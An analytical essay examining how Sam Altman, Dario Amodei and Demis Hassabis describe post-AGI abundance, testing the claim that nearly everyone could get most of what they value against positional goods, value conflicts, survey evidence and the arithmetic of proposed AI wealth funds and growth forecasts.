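# How AI lab leaders describe post-AGI abundance satisfying nearly everyone

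## What the promise of abundance says and what it leaves open

Post-AGI abundance is the forecast that advanced AI will make most goods, services and discoveries cheap and plentiful, and the world so rich that nearly everyone could live well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human abilities across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The forecast draws a good deal on science fiction. Axios noted in *Altman's hazy AI utopia* that many AI enthusiasts cite Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, whose characters have no material wants but still look for meaning.

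Three heads of AI companies have set out the forecast at length: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. They describe the technology slightly differently. Hassabis told Billy Perrigo of TIME, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and his test is whether a system could have arrived at general relativity from the information Einstein had. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoids "AGI" as imprecise and instead describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Altman's later essays are about superintelligence,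 meaning AI well beyond the best humans.

None of the three says outright that nearly everyone will get most of what they value, though some of their phrases come close. The claim is an inference from what they wrote.

### The texts and their conditions

The earliest text is "Moore's Law for Everything", which Altman (2021) posted on 16 March of that year. He predicted "enough wealth for everyone to have what they need" if society manages the AI revolution responsibly. In his opening paragraph, he warned that power would shift from labor to capital and that, if policy did not adapt, most people would end up worse off than they were in 2021. To prevent this, he proposed taxing companies and land to pay every adult citizen a yearly dividend.

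By *The Intelligence Age* (23 September 2024), Altman was describing much more than meeting people's needs. "Everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", he wrote, in a paragraph that Losey (2024) quotes in full. Read literally, this puts the worst-off person of the future above the best-off person of 2024. But "can" expresses only a possibility, and Altman immediately added that prosperity does not necessarily make people happy. He also warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and that serves mostly the rich. OpenAI repeated the sentence about everyone's lives on its site, in *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, and described that future as "not far off".

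The broadest wording is in Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025). He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and wrote that with these two "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". The claim therefore depends on good governance, and even then describes only what is possible in theory. A later company statement, OpenAI's *Our principles*, is more modest. It says that most people, rather than everyone, could live more meaningful lives than most can today, and OpenAI does not regard even that as guaranteed.

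In his October 2024 essay, Amodei comes closest to the promise when he hopes for a "positive-sum outcome where everyone is better off", though people can be better off and still lack most of what they value. He presents the whole vision, including his forecasts for health and economic growth, as what might happen "if everything goes right". He expects that people who are behind will not fully catch up in the first few years, and he grants that some readers may not find his world desirable at all, because it embodies political choices they do not share. In January 2026 he published a sequel on the dangers, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a warning that government, companies and the public underestimate what could go wrong.

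Hassabis's account comes mostly from interviews he gave in 2025. In TIME, on 27 April, he said the optimistic view of the world in ten years was "maximum human flourishing", if people build AI "properly and responsibly". He expects an era of "radical abundance" once AI has helped to solve problems such as disease and energy, and he argues that scarcity of resources is a major source of conflict. He left open whether societies can distribute the gains fairly and widely, and said that top economists should be thinking about it. He still held his forecast in February 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) that he expected a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, after a turbulent transition.

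All three men run businesses that sell the technology whose benefits they forecast. Axios pointed out that *The Intelligence Age* appeared while OpenAI was reportedly closing an investment round of about $6 billion. Amodei raised the problem himself, writing that AI companies that dwell on the benefits "can come off like propagandists". Their promises therefore need to be checked against something other than their own confidence, though what they admit against their own interests deserves rather more trust.

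### From riches to satisfied wants

Getting from "AI makes us rich" to "nearly everyone gets most of what they value" takes three separate claims:

1. **Growth.** Output has to rise a great deal.
2. **Distribution.** The gains have to reach people, within each country and across countries.
3. **Compatibility.** People's wants have to be such that meeting one person's does not rule out meeting another's.

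The leaders say most about growth, and they mainly concede that technology will not settle how its gains are distributed. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman wrote that greater equality does not seem "technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labor could easily go wrong. US wealth is already unevenly distributed. Losey, commenting on *The Intelligence Age*, cited Federal Reserve figures showing that the top 1% of households held 30.2% of it in the second quarter of 2024 and the top 10% held 66.7%.

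Compatibility gets the least attention of the three, and it can fail even if growth and distribution both go perfectly. One reason is positional goods, a term the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things whose worth depends on having more of them, or better ones, than other people. Hirsch included things scarce by nature, such as a secluded stretch of coast, and things scarce because of how society works, such as senior jobs. Extra output cannot give them to everyone. For example, a degree that gives a job applicant an advantage stops doing so once every applicant has one.

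The other source is value conflict, in which people want different things and one person's ideals or wants can be met only if another's are not. In competition for a positional good, by contrast, people all want the same thing and there is not enough of it.

Suppose a town has ten people who each earn $20,000 a year. AI raises each person's income to $200,000, and the prices of ordinary goods don't change. All ten eat better and get better medicine, but there is still only one plot on the beach. If everyone is willing to spend the same share of income on it as before, the bids and the price rise tenfold, and the same person gets the plot. (In his 2021 essay, Altman similarly expected land, as one of the few truly finite assets, to gain value faster than it had historically.) There is also still only one top rank in chess, at school or on the town council. And if six of the ten wanted the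 law to forbid assisted dying while four wanted it to allow the practice, they still disagree after their incomes rise.

Technology can resolve some conflicts of this kind. Amodei mentions lab-grown meat as a way to rely less on carbon-intensive factory farming, and if it were cheap and good enough, it would also give people who object to slaughter and people who like steak less to fight about. But a cheaper substitute wouldn't satisfy someone who wants assisted dying outlawed for everyone. Altman's description of alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, runs into the same difficulty. He wants systems that act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", but in the town of ten there is no single answer to what the residents collectively want from the law on assisted dying. He recognizes that the question is open, since he asks for a public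 conversation about how to define collective alignment.

The optimists' best reply is that "most of what they value" is a much weaker phrase than "everything they value". Suppose that each resident puts 70% of the weight on things that growth can supply, such as food, health and free time, and 10% each on the beach plot, the top rank and the preferred law. Someone who loses all three contests still has 70% of what they value, which is well over half, so the promise holds.

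The result depends on the weights, though. If what growth can supply has a weight of 40% and each contest has 20%, anyone who loses all three contests is left with 40%. The six who win the vote have at least 60%. The four who lose it fall below half unless they hold the plot or the top rank. The promise therefore fails for two to four of the ten, and even two is too many to say that "nearly everyone" is satisfied.

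People's wants may also grow. Altman expects people to find "new things to want", with expectations rising as quickly as capabilities. If satisfaction means the share of their wants that people can meet, it stays the same when their wants and their ability to meet them grow at the same rate. People would then be far better off than their grandparents but no closer to having most of what they want. The leaders' own phrases mostly support the promise of lives better than today's, rather than the promise of satisfied wants.

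### How much people care about relative position

Amodei doubts that rank matters much. He observes that most people are not the best in the world at anything and that this does not seem to bother them. Survey researchers have tested something close to this for almost thirty years, mostly with a method from Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's *Is More Always Better?* (1998). Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with identical prices. In the first, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000; in the second, the respondent earns $100,000 and other people earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

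The answers varied widely by good. Physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least, according to the 1998 paper's summary, as quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa*. In their 2005 follow-up, Solnick and Hemenway found health and safety among the least positional. This helps the optimists' case, since curing disease is the benefit Amodei and Hassabis both put first, and few people seem to want health mainly to be healthier than others.

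A convenience sample from one school of public health is weak evidence about people in general. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) repeated the design in France and got mostly consistent results. The largest test, *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024), surveyed 1,552 people aged 18 to 75 in Germany and let them answer that they had no preference. The income question offered a choice between €3,000 a month while others get €2,000, and €4,000 while others get €6,000.

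| Item | Chose the relative advantage | Chose the larger absolute amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure time | 25.3% | 50.5% |
| Debt | 16.4% | 45.9% |

For income, 32.8% chose the relative advantage, the highest share for any item. At Harvard, half did, even though the German respondents had to give up only a quarter of their income to have more than others. The extra answer option probably explains part of the difference. A child's IQ had the next highest share, close to that for income, and was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

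Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, argued that the original design does not separate a wish for status from a preference for equality. The gap between the respondent and everyone else is $25,000 in the first Harvard world and $100,000 in the second, so a person who simply dislikes large gaps would also pick the first. Celse and colleagues (2021) found some support for this objection in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, where most participants showed egalitarian preferences when asked about several aspects of health. Behringer and colleagues partly answer the objection. They also asked people how much they compare themselves with others, and those who compare more were more likely to choose the relative advantage on every item except debt. A wish for status therefore seems to explain some of the choices, though the raw percentages may overstate how many.

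Goods also do not divide neatly into positional and non-positional. Alpizar and colleagues (2005), in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, found that relative standing matters to people even for vacation and insurance, and that the absolute amount matters even for cars and housing. So more and better housing would satisfy only part of what people want from a house. That fits the weighted version of the ten-person town better than the all-or-nothing one, but the surveys do not measure the weights. If a person chooses $50,000 and first place over $100,000 and last place, we learn about one trade-off, but not how much of everything they value depends on rank. None of the survey questions address value conflicts.

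In the German data, respondents who were satisfied with their income were somewhat more likely to choose earning more than others over earning a larger sum, though the link was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for all their other measures together. They interpret this as people who feel short of money taking the larger sum because they need it. If so, abundance could make people more concerned with rank as it reduces material shortage, and data from people who still feel short of money would understate how much rank will matter to those who don't.

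## How Sam Altman expects cheap goods and shared ownership to spread the gains

In his 2021 essay, Altman wrote that people could afford a good life if they got more money or if prices fell. He expected AI to lower prices, and he proposed a national fund to give people money. He also promised cheap goods in his later essays, but he did not mention the fund in the two he published in 2025. OpenAI brought back a version of it in 2026.

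### Prices that halve every two years

Altman argues that labor is the main cost at many stages of making a product. Once AI and robots can do the work, he expects the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero and the prices of goods to follow. In his example, robots build a house on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. The house costs about as much as renting the robots, and the rent is also low if other robots made them.

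Altman asked readers to imagine the price of everything, including housing, education and food, halving every two years for decades. The pace comes from Moore's law, the observation that chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. After ten years, prices would have halved five times, to 1/32 of where they started, so something that cost $320 would cost $10.

The buyer in this example already owns the land, which matters a lot because Altman assumed that land would roughly double in value in a decade. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a month, with $700 going to things robots can make and $300 to the land under its home. If the price of robot-made goods halves every two years, the $700 falls to about $22 after ten years, while the $300 rises to $600. The household then pays about $622 for the same life, a saving of 38%, compared with 97% if land had also halved in price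 every two years. Four years later, in *Three Observations*, Altman was warier still, writing that the prices of land and luxury goods "may rise even more dramatically" than other prices fall.

A second difficulty, which Altman recognized, is that cheaper labor lowers wages as well as prices, and someone with no income cannot buy even cheap goods. He therefore warned that most people would end up worse off if policy did not adapt. He thought people would still have jobs, but that many of those jobs would create little economic value as we now measure it. A government that relied on taxing wages would then have less and less to hand out.

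### The American Equity Fund

Altman therefore proposed taxing companies and land, where he expected most of the wealth to be. Each year, his American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the market value of large companies, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, paid in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payment of shares and cash to use however they liked.

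Altman preferred a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. He also wanted citizens to have a stake in companies doing well. If companies issued new shares each year to pay the 2.5% tax and citizens kept them all, the original shareholders' stake would fall to about 78% after ten years and to half after about 28.

The essay includes an estimate of the payment, and the steps are easy to check:

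1. US companies were worth about $50 trillion in 2021 and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double in ten years, to $160 trillion together.
2. He assumed that the tax itself would lower these values by 15%, which leaves $136 trillion.
3. A 2.5% tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
4. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each. Altman gives about $13,500.

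Roughly $8,500 of this would come as shares and $5,100 as cash. The estimate assumes that company values double, which Altman based on their average growth over the past century rather than on an AI boom. At 2021 values, the same calculation gives $6,800.

Altman added that the money would buy far more than in 2021, because technology would have made goods cheaper. How much more depends on what people spend it on. If every price halved every two years, $13,600 would buy what $435,000 had bought ten years earlier. For the household that spends $300 of every $1,000 on land, the same $13,600 would buy what about $22,000 had bought. That would help a lot, but most people could not live well on it alone.

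Under Altman's plan, the full tax rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50%, so payments would start small. Nobody could sell future payments or borrow against them. Altman also suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money.

### What a tax economist made of it

Altman defended the plan at an online seminar in early 2022 hosted by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The other speaker was William Gale, a tax specialist at the Brookings Institution. According to GovAI's transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but said that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

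Gale was kinder. He agreed that income tax falls mostly on labor and would be the wrong tax to rely on, and he loved the idea of making everybody an owner. His main worry was that if the government taxes companies and land, people will avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht does not go up in value or compound, so it cannot produce the runaway concentration of wealth he wanted to prevent.

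A stronger answer would have been that the company pays the tax under Altman's plan, so it still owes its 2.5% after an investor sells shares to buy gold. Companies have more room to avoid the tax, since they could stay private, move abroad, or pay cash to shareholders instead of investing it. In his essay, Altman had acknowledged all three and called the payouts a larger problem than moving abroad. For companies that moved, he proposed a test based on the share of their revenue earned in America. At the seminar, he said he hoped all countries would eventually agree on one rate, but admitted that this was probably "a pipe dream". Gale thought the international problem could be solved, since the US already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

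Gale also worried about valuation, because many assets have no market price. Altman chose listed companies because they have one. For land, he had suggested using local governments' assessments. If too many sale prices in an area differed greatly from the official estimates, the authorities would reassess every property there.

Gale also questioned how far prices would fall. Services that get no more productive become relatively expensive as the rest of the economy improves, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A haircut, for example, takes about as long as it did 300 years ago. Gale expected healthcare and education to improve more slowly than computing because they involve a lot of human contact. He said Altman could claim a victory if productivity doubled every four years in just half of the economy. Suppose that a household splits $1,000 evenly between the two halves, and that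 prices halve every four years in the fast half but don't change in the slow half. After ten years, it would pay about $590 for the same things, compared with $31 if all prices halved every two years. In his essay, Altman looked forward to AI doctors and teachers, so the disagreement is partly about whether people will accept them.

The most damaging exchange began when Jenny Xiao, in the audience, pointed out that many developing countries had caught up through cheap labor, which rich countries with AGI would no longer need. Altman answered, "I think we will eventually need a global solution," but did not offer one. Gale added that until such a solution existed, resources would flow toward the US and Europe. Altman later said that low-wage countries might benefit most from AI, but that he had not thought about it in depth and could be "totally wrong". The American Equity Fund would pay only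 Americans, so even if it worked perfectly, it would exclude more than 90% of the world's people.

### From computing power back to a public fund

By 2024, when he published *The Intelligence Age*, Altman was focusing on the supply of AI itself. To keep AI from becoming mainly a tool for the rich, he wanted to "drive down the cost of compute [computing power] and make it abundant", as quoted by Axios. Fast Company Middle East objected that this treats fair distribution as a matter of producing enough chips and energy, when AI seems more likely to concentrate intelligence among people who already have resources and skills.

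I think the objection is right about income, though cheap AI would still be useful to nearly everyone.

 A translator who can use AI for a few cents a page gains little at work if her customers can use it too.

In *Three Observations*, Altman reported that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every year. He suggested spreading the benefits by giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" or by pushing the price of intelligence as low as possible. Unlike the 2021 fund, a compute budget would reach people outside the US. In *The Gentle Singularity*, four months later, Altman wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He expected the world to get rich enough to consider policies it never could before. He also expected a new social contract to emerge gradually over decades, whereas in 2021 he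 had called for a change in policy as drastic as the change in technology. He did not say what the contract would contain.

OpenAI returned to the idea of shared ownership in an April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Its main proposal for distributing the gains is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI. The Next Web (2026) compared the fund to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenues.

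Every citizen would have a stake in the fund, including those who own no investments, and the returns could go to them directly. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to fill it. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, pointed to Altman's old 2.5% share tax as one way, but OpenAI's paper does not adopt that tax. The paper does suggest higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on lasting profits from AI and possibly on automated labor. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, these are meant to keep programs such as Social Security funded. OpenAI gives no tax rate, target size for the fund or timetable, and calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

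The plan has changed in two important ways since 2021. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* doesn't list a land tax, though land supplied more than a third of the money in Altman's original calculation and he still expects its price to rise. Citizens would also now receive returns from a fund, whereas Altman had wanted to give them shares directly. He had told the GovAI audience that people given $3,000 would resent the next rise in Amazon's share price, but would enjoy it if they had been given an Amazon share instead. Gale saw little difference in the short run, but thought people would be more likely to save shares than cash.

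OpenAI also conceded in the paper that the gains might concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI". It acknowledged that solutions "must ultimately be global", but the fund it proposes is national.

### What governments and critics did with the idea

American politicians quickly took up public ownership. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that making the public a partner in AI would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies (announced by his office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The companies would make a single transfer of shares to a fund run by a seven-member commission. The LPE Project describes the mechanism as a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. Altman proposed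 taxing them the same way in 2021, but at 2.5% a year.

OpenAI discussed giving the government up to 5% of itself. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI would donate the shares to help start the Public Wealth Fund. The Fulcrum estimated that the stakes would be worth around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta did the same.

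These plans differ enormously in size. Suppose that a fund can pay out 4% of its holdings each year and divides the money among 250 million adults:

| Plan | What the fund receives | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | $3.4 trillion every year | $13,600 |
| Sanders's bill (2026) | $7 trillion in shares, once | $1,120 |
| 5% stakes in AI companies (2026) | $800 billion in shares, once | $128 |

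The 2021 plan pays more because it taxes every large company and all private land every year and distributes everything it collects. The 5% stakes are together worth less than a quarter of what the plan would raise in a single year.

Ethan Zuckerman made a related criticism in Prospect, that such a fund could not replace even a small part of American workers' wages, which totaled almost $12 trillion in 2024. Replacing a tenth of them would cost $1.2 trillion a year. At a 4% payout, that requires holdings of $30 trillion, more than four times Sanders's fund and almost forty times the 5% stakes. Sanders replies in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the fund would grow along with the companies. That is plausible, since AI that replaced so many workers would presumably be very profitable. But some of the gains may go to customers through lower prices, and some may go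 to firms that use AI, whose profits a fund that owns only AI companies would not share.

Other critics worry that ownership would give the government a conflict of interest. Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argued that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have reason to clear away regulations and suppress competition, because its fund would gain when their shares rose. Axios noted a similar conflict over decisions on whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Independent management could help. The Hoover Institution cites Canada's arrangement, in which a board rather than elected officials sets investment policy. But Norway's roughly $2 trillion fund, widely regarded as the best governed in the world, still faces political disputes over which companies to exclude. Altman's plan has a similar conflict, because he wanted every voter to have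 a reason to want share prices to rise. He recognized this and called for strong government leadership to balance that desire against protecting the environment and human rights.

By late August, none of this had produced a fund. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) summarized a Congressional Research Service report, which found that companies or shareholders could challenge the Sanders bill on constitutional grounds and that nobody had released details of Trump's talks as of July. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in OpenAI funding for 14 research projects, including work on taxation and social wealth funds, with results due in 2027.

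### Who sets the bounds

A fund can give people money, but they may still want incompatible things. Altman's 2021 essay partly addresses this. He argued that when there is little growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, and democracy turns antagonistic as they "seek to vote money away from each other". High growth, in his view, reduces these fights. He offered no evidence for this, and his proposed constitutional limit on the tax suggests that he expected some fights over money to continue. His argument also doesn't cover disagreements that aren't about money, such as those over abortion.

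Asked at GovAI in 2022 whether any jobs would remain after AGI, Altman said that people with more money than they can spend still want to buy status, and that "the human desire for status is unlimited". He meant this as a reason to expect new kinds of work. But status is a positional good, so an unlimited desire for it will go unmet however much the economy produces. Equal dividends would not change how people rank by wealth.

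At the same seminar, he asked how to decide "whose values to align the AGI to" if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment. He wanted people to have a say in a constitution for AI that would distribute power and set guardrails, rather than have everybody on Earth vote on every decision. He later wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that users should have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on".

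The formula works well for many disagreements. If one person wants an AI tutor that teaches the Bible and another wants one that teaches atheism, each can have their own. The formula works less well when people care about what others do. If one user wants help drawing a cartoon that mocks a prophet and another wants nobody to draw it, personalized AI cannot satisfy both, so the bounds have to favor one of them. If society decides by majority vote, the minority loses, as it did over assisted dying in the town of ten.

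On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and treats a user's instructions as normally the best guide to that. This is close to the freedom in Altman's formula, but the formula leaves society to set the firm boundaries, and in practice OpenAI has set them for its own models.

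OpenAI has a practical defense, since a company that releases a model has to set limits and cannot wait until a whole society agrees on them. The law also constrains what OpenAI may do, and publishing the document lets outsiders criticize its choices, though OpenAI decides whether to act on the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in its April paper, which said that alignment should not be "defined only by engineers or executives behind closed doors" and that governments should create ways for a representative public to contribute. None of the 14 projects OpenAI chose to fund in August is about how the public would contribute.

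## How Dario Amodei expects progress to reach the poor and values to converge

Unlike Altman, who begins with prices and dividends, Amodei begins with medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he estimates how much faster science might advance with millions of AI systems doing research, and then considers how widely the results might spread. He also argues that people's basic values tend to lead them to similar conclusions, which would ease some of the conflicts that growth doesn't resolve.

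### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei starts from the economist's idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory with unlimited intelligence may likewise lack data or have to wait for cells to grow. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits slow things down, and the laws of physics are fixed. These limits would hold AI back a great deal at first, but over time he expects it to find ways around some of them, for example by developing experiments on cells that replace slower ones on live animals.

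Amodei thinks intelligence matters a lot in biology because, by his estimate, more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue them in parallel. Amodei concludes that AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

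Amodei guesses that AI could cure most mental illness, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and extend human lifespans to about 150 years.

The late discoveries are weaker evidence than he suggests. By his own account, some, such as mRNA vaccines, were late because the scientific establishment did not support promising work, which is a different problem from a shortage of clever people. Regulation is a bigger difficulty, and it makes even his medical timetable depend partly on politics. In 2024 he estimated that a very effective drug could get through trials and approval in about a year. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) put the typical time at seven to eight years in the US and Europe and warned that AI would "jam or overload" the system unless regulators reformed it.

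Amodei's confidence falls as human institutions become more important. He is surest about biology. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about rapid growth in poor countries, since corruption and weak governments can defeat a good plan. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to help peace and democracy by default. In a conflict, unlike in medicine, both sides can use AI, and autocrats can use it for propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely".

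### What would reach the poorest countries

Amodei is most optimistic about the poor sharing in advances in health. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, and he expects AI to plan such campaigns better than people do. Some new treatments, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once, would also be easier to deliver. Even so, he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He suggests aiming to make the developing world substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today, even if rich countries are healthier still.

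Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, matching the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late 20th century. The other half would come from new technology spreading. He writes that this would raise incomes in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a person to China's current level in 5 to 10 years, and lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current US level of about $75,000.

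| Starting income per head | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000, constant population | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| $2,000, population growing 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| $12,100, constant population | $30,100 | $75,000 |

China's income is about $13,000 per person, so the first claim nearly holds after ten years with a constant population, but not after five. Sub-Saharan Africa's population is growing at about 2.5% a year, which would leave its income per person about a quarter below China's current level after ten years. The second claim holds only for countries that start near $12,000. India, at about $2,700, would reach about $16,700 in ten years. A country that starts at $2,000 would need 20 years of such growth to reach $75,000, even with a constant population.

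Rich countries would presumably be growing too. If income per head rose by 10% a year in the US and 20% in Africa, the ratio of US to African income would fall from 37 to about 16 after a decade, but the gap in dollars would widen from $73,000 to about $182,000.

Amodei says none of this will happen by default. He also concedes that automation makes development harder for countries that haven't industrialized yet, the problem Jenny Xiao raised with Altman. He leaves that problem to economists and policymakers.

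### Access, jobs and wealth in rich countries

For rich countries, Amodei considers access to new treatments separately from the distribution of wealth. He is fairly optimistic about access because markets there tend to make valuable technologies cheap, as they did with mobile phones, and because voters would demand treatments that add decades to their lives, which their governments would be able to provide.

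This is plausible for a drug against aging, which helps each patient just as much when others take it too. It is less convincing for the cognitive enhancement drugs he also mentions. Many people in the German survey wanted a child to be cleverer than others, and a drug that every child takes can't make each of them cleverer than the rest.

Amodei finds it harder to say how wealth will be distributed. In 2024 he expected people to keep earning for a while through comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But he thought AI would eventually become too cheap and capable for this to work. A large universal basic income might then be "a small part of a solution". He also suggested that AI systems could hand out resources according to criteria derived from human values, or that people could be paid in Whuffie, the reputation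 currency of a Cory Doctorow novel. He endorsed none of these and thought nobody had yet envisioned the answer well.

By January 2026, Amodei was more worried and more specific. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his 2025 warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He argued that people moved to factories when machines took over farming, but AI would also be good at the new jobs displaced workers tried to take. He feared that people with lower cognitive ability could become an unemployed or badly paid "underclass". He also put less trust in comparative advantage, because if an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even a tiny cost of arranging the trade could make hiring the person pointless.

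His other worry was that the very rich would buy political control. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of US GDP, which would be about $600 billion today, and the richest person already had about $700 billion. Amodei could imagine AI producing personal fortunes in the trillions. He argued that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing ordinary people, and that they could lose their influence once it no longer needs them.

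His own company is part of this concentration. Fortune (2026) quoted him as "somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". In November an investment firm's chief executive estimated that Anthropic's team was worth more than the bottom third of US households, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* (2026). Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they would still decide who benefits.

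Amodei accepts that private giving is not enough. In January he called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. In June he warned of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, but gave no rates.

A calculation in one of Amodei's January footnotes suggests that the choice of tax matters a lot. He puts the value of all labor at $60 trillion a year and imagines an AI company that does a quarter of that work for a fifth of what people cost. The company's revenue would be $3 trillion a year, but the workers it replaced would have earned $15 trillion. If they found no other work, even a tax that took all the company's revenue would replace only a fifth of their wages. Its customers would save the other $12 trillion, and some of that would reach the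 public as lower prices. Governments would have to tax the firms that use AI, or their shareholders, to collect much of the rest.

At the same time as the June essay, Anthropic published its own plan for the US, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which matches policies to three levels of disruption. At around 5% unemployment, the company proposes measures such as training grants and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. At 10%, its priority is more generous unemployment insurance. It considers basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, and says it is less certain about the right answers there. Altman made shared ownership the center of his 2021 plan, whereas Anthropic keeps it mostly for the worst case. Anthropic would, however, let existing capital accounts hold stakes in AI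 companies much earlier.

### People who opt out and countries left outside

Some people will refuse AI's benefits, as some refuse vaccines, which Amodei calls the opt-out problem. He fears that people who make poor decisions will turn down the tools that could help them decide better, and will fall further and further behind. He doesn't think it would be ethical to coerce them. He expects the problem to fade, because most people who complain about a new technology end up using it.

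Someone who values a life without AI can get it by refusing AI, but the conflict is harder when nobody can refuse individually. For example, one of Amodei's suggestions for fighting malaria is a gene drive, which spreads a chosen gene through a wild population and could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. He likes that this takes one or a few central actions instead of treating millions of people, but that also means a villager who objects to exterminating a species can't opt out. Most people would probably accept the extermination to save children's lives, but it would still go against the villager's wishes.

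Amodei would make some of the sharing between countries conditional. Under what he calls the "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition then uses its military superiority as pressure and offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually its rivals decide they are better off taking the same deal than competing.

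In June 2026, Amodei kept the idea and spelled out more of its terms. Members would share chips, defend one another and coordinate drug approval, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. He wants membership to grow more attractive and staying outside less so, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

This is hard to reconcile with universal access, at least until everyone has joined, because a reward is an incentive only if those who refuse the terms go without it. China has about a sixth of the world's people. Its own AI would give them some of the benefits, but if they missed most of the gains, those gains would not reach "nearly everyone". Amodei acknowledges that they also have no voice in what their government does. He could reduce the problem by withholding chips while letting cures go everywhere, but he doesn't make that distinction in either essay. His best defense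 is that AI-powered repression might harm people more than better medicine would help them, so pressing their governments to give up that repression could benefit them in the long run.

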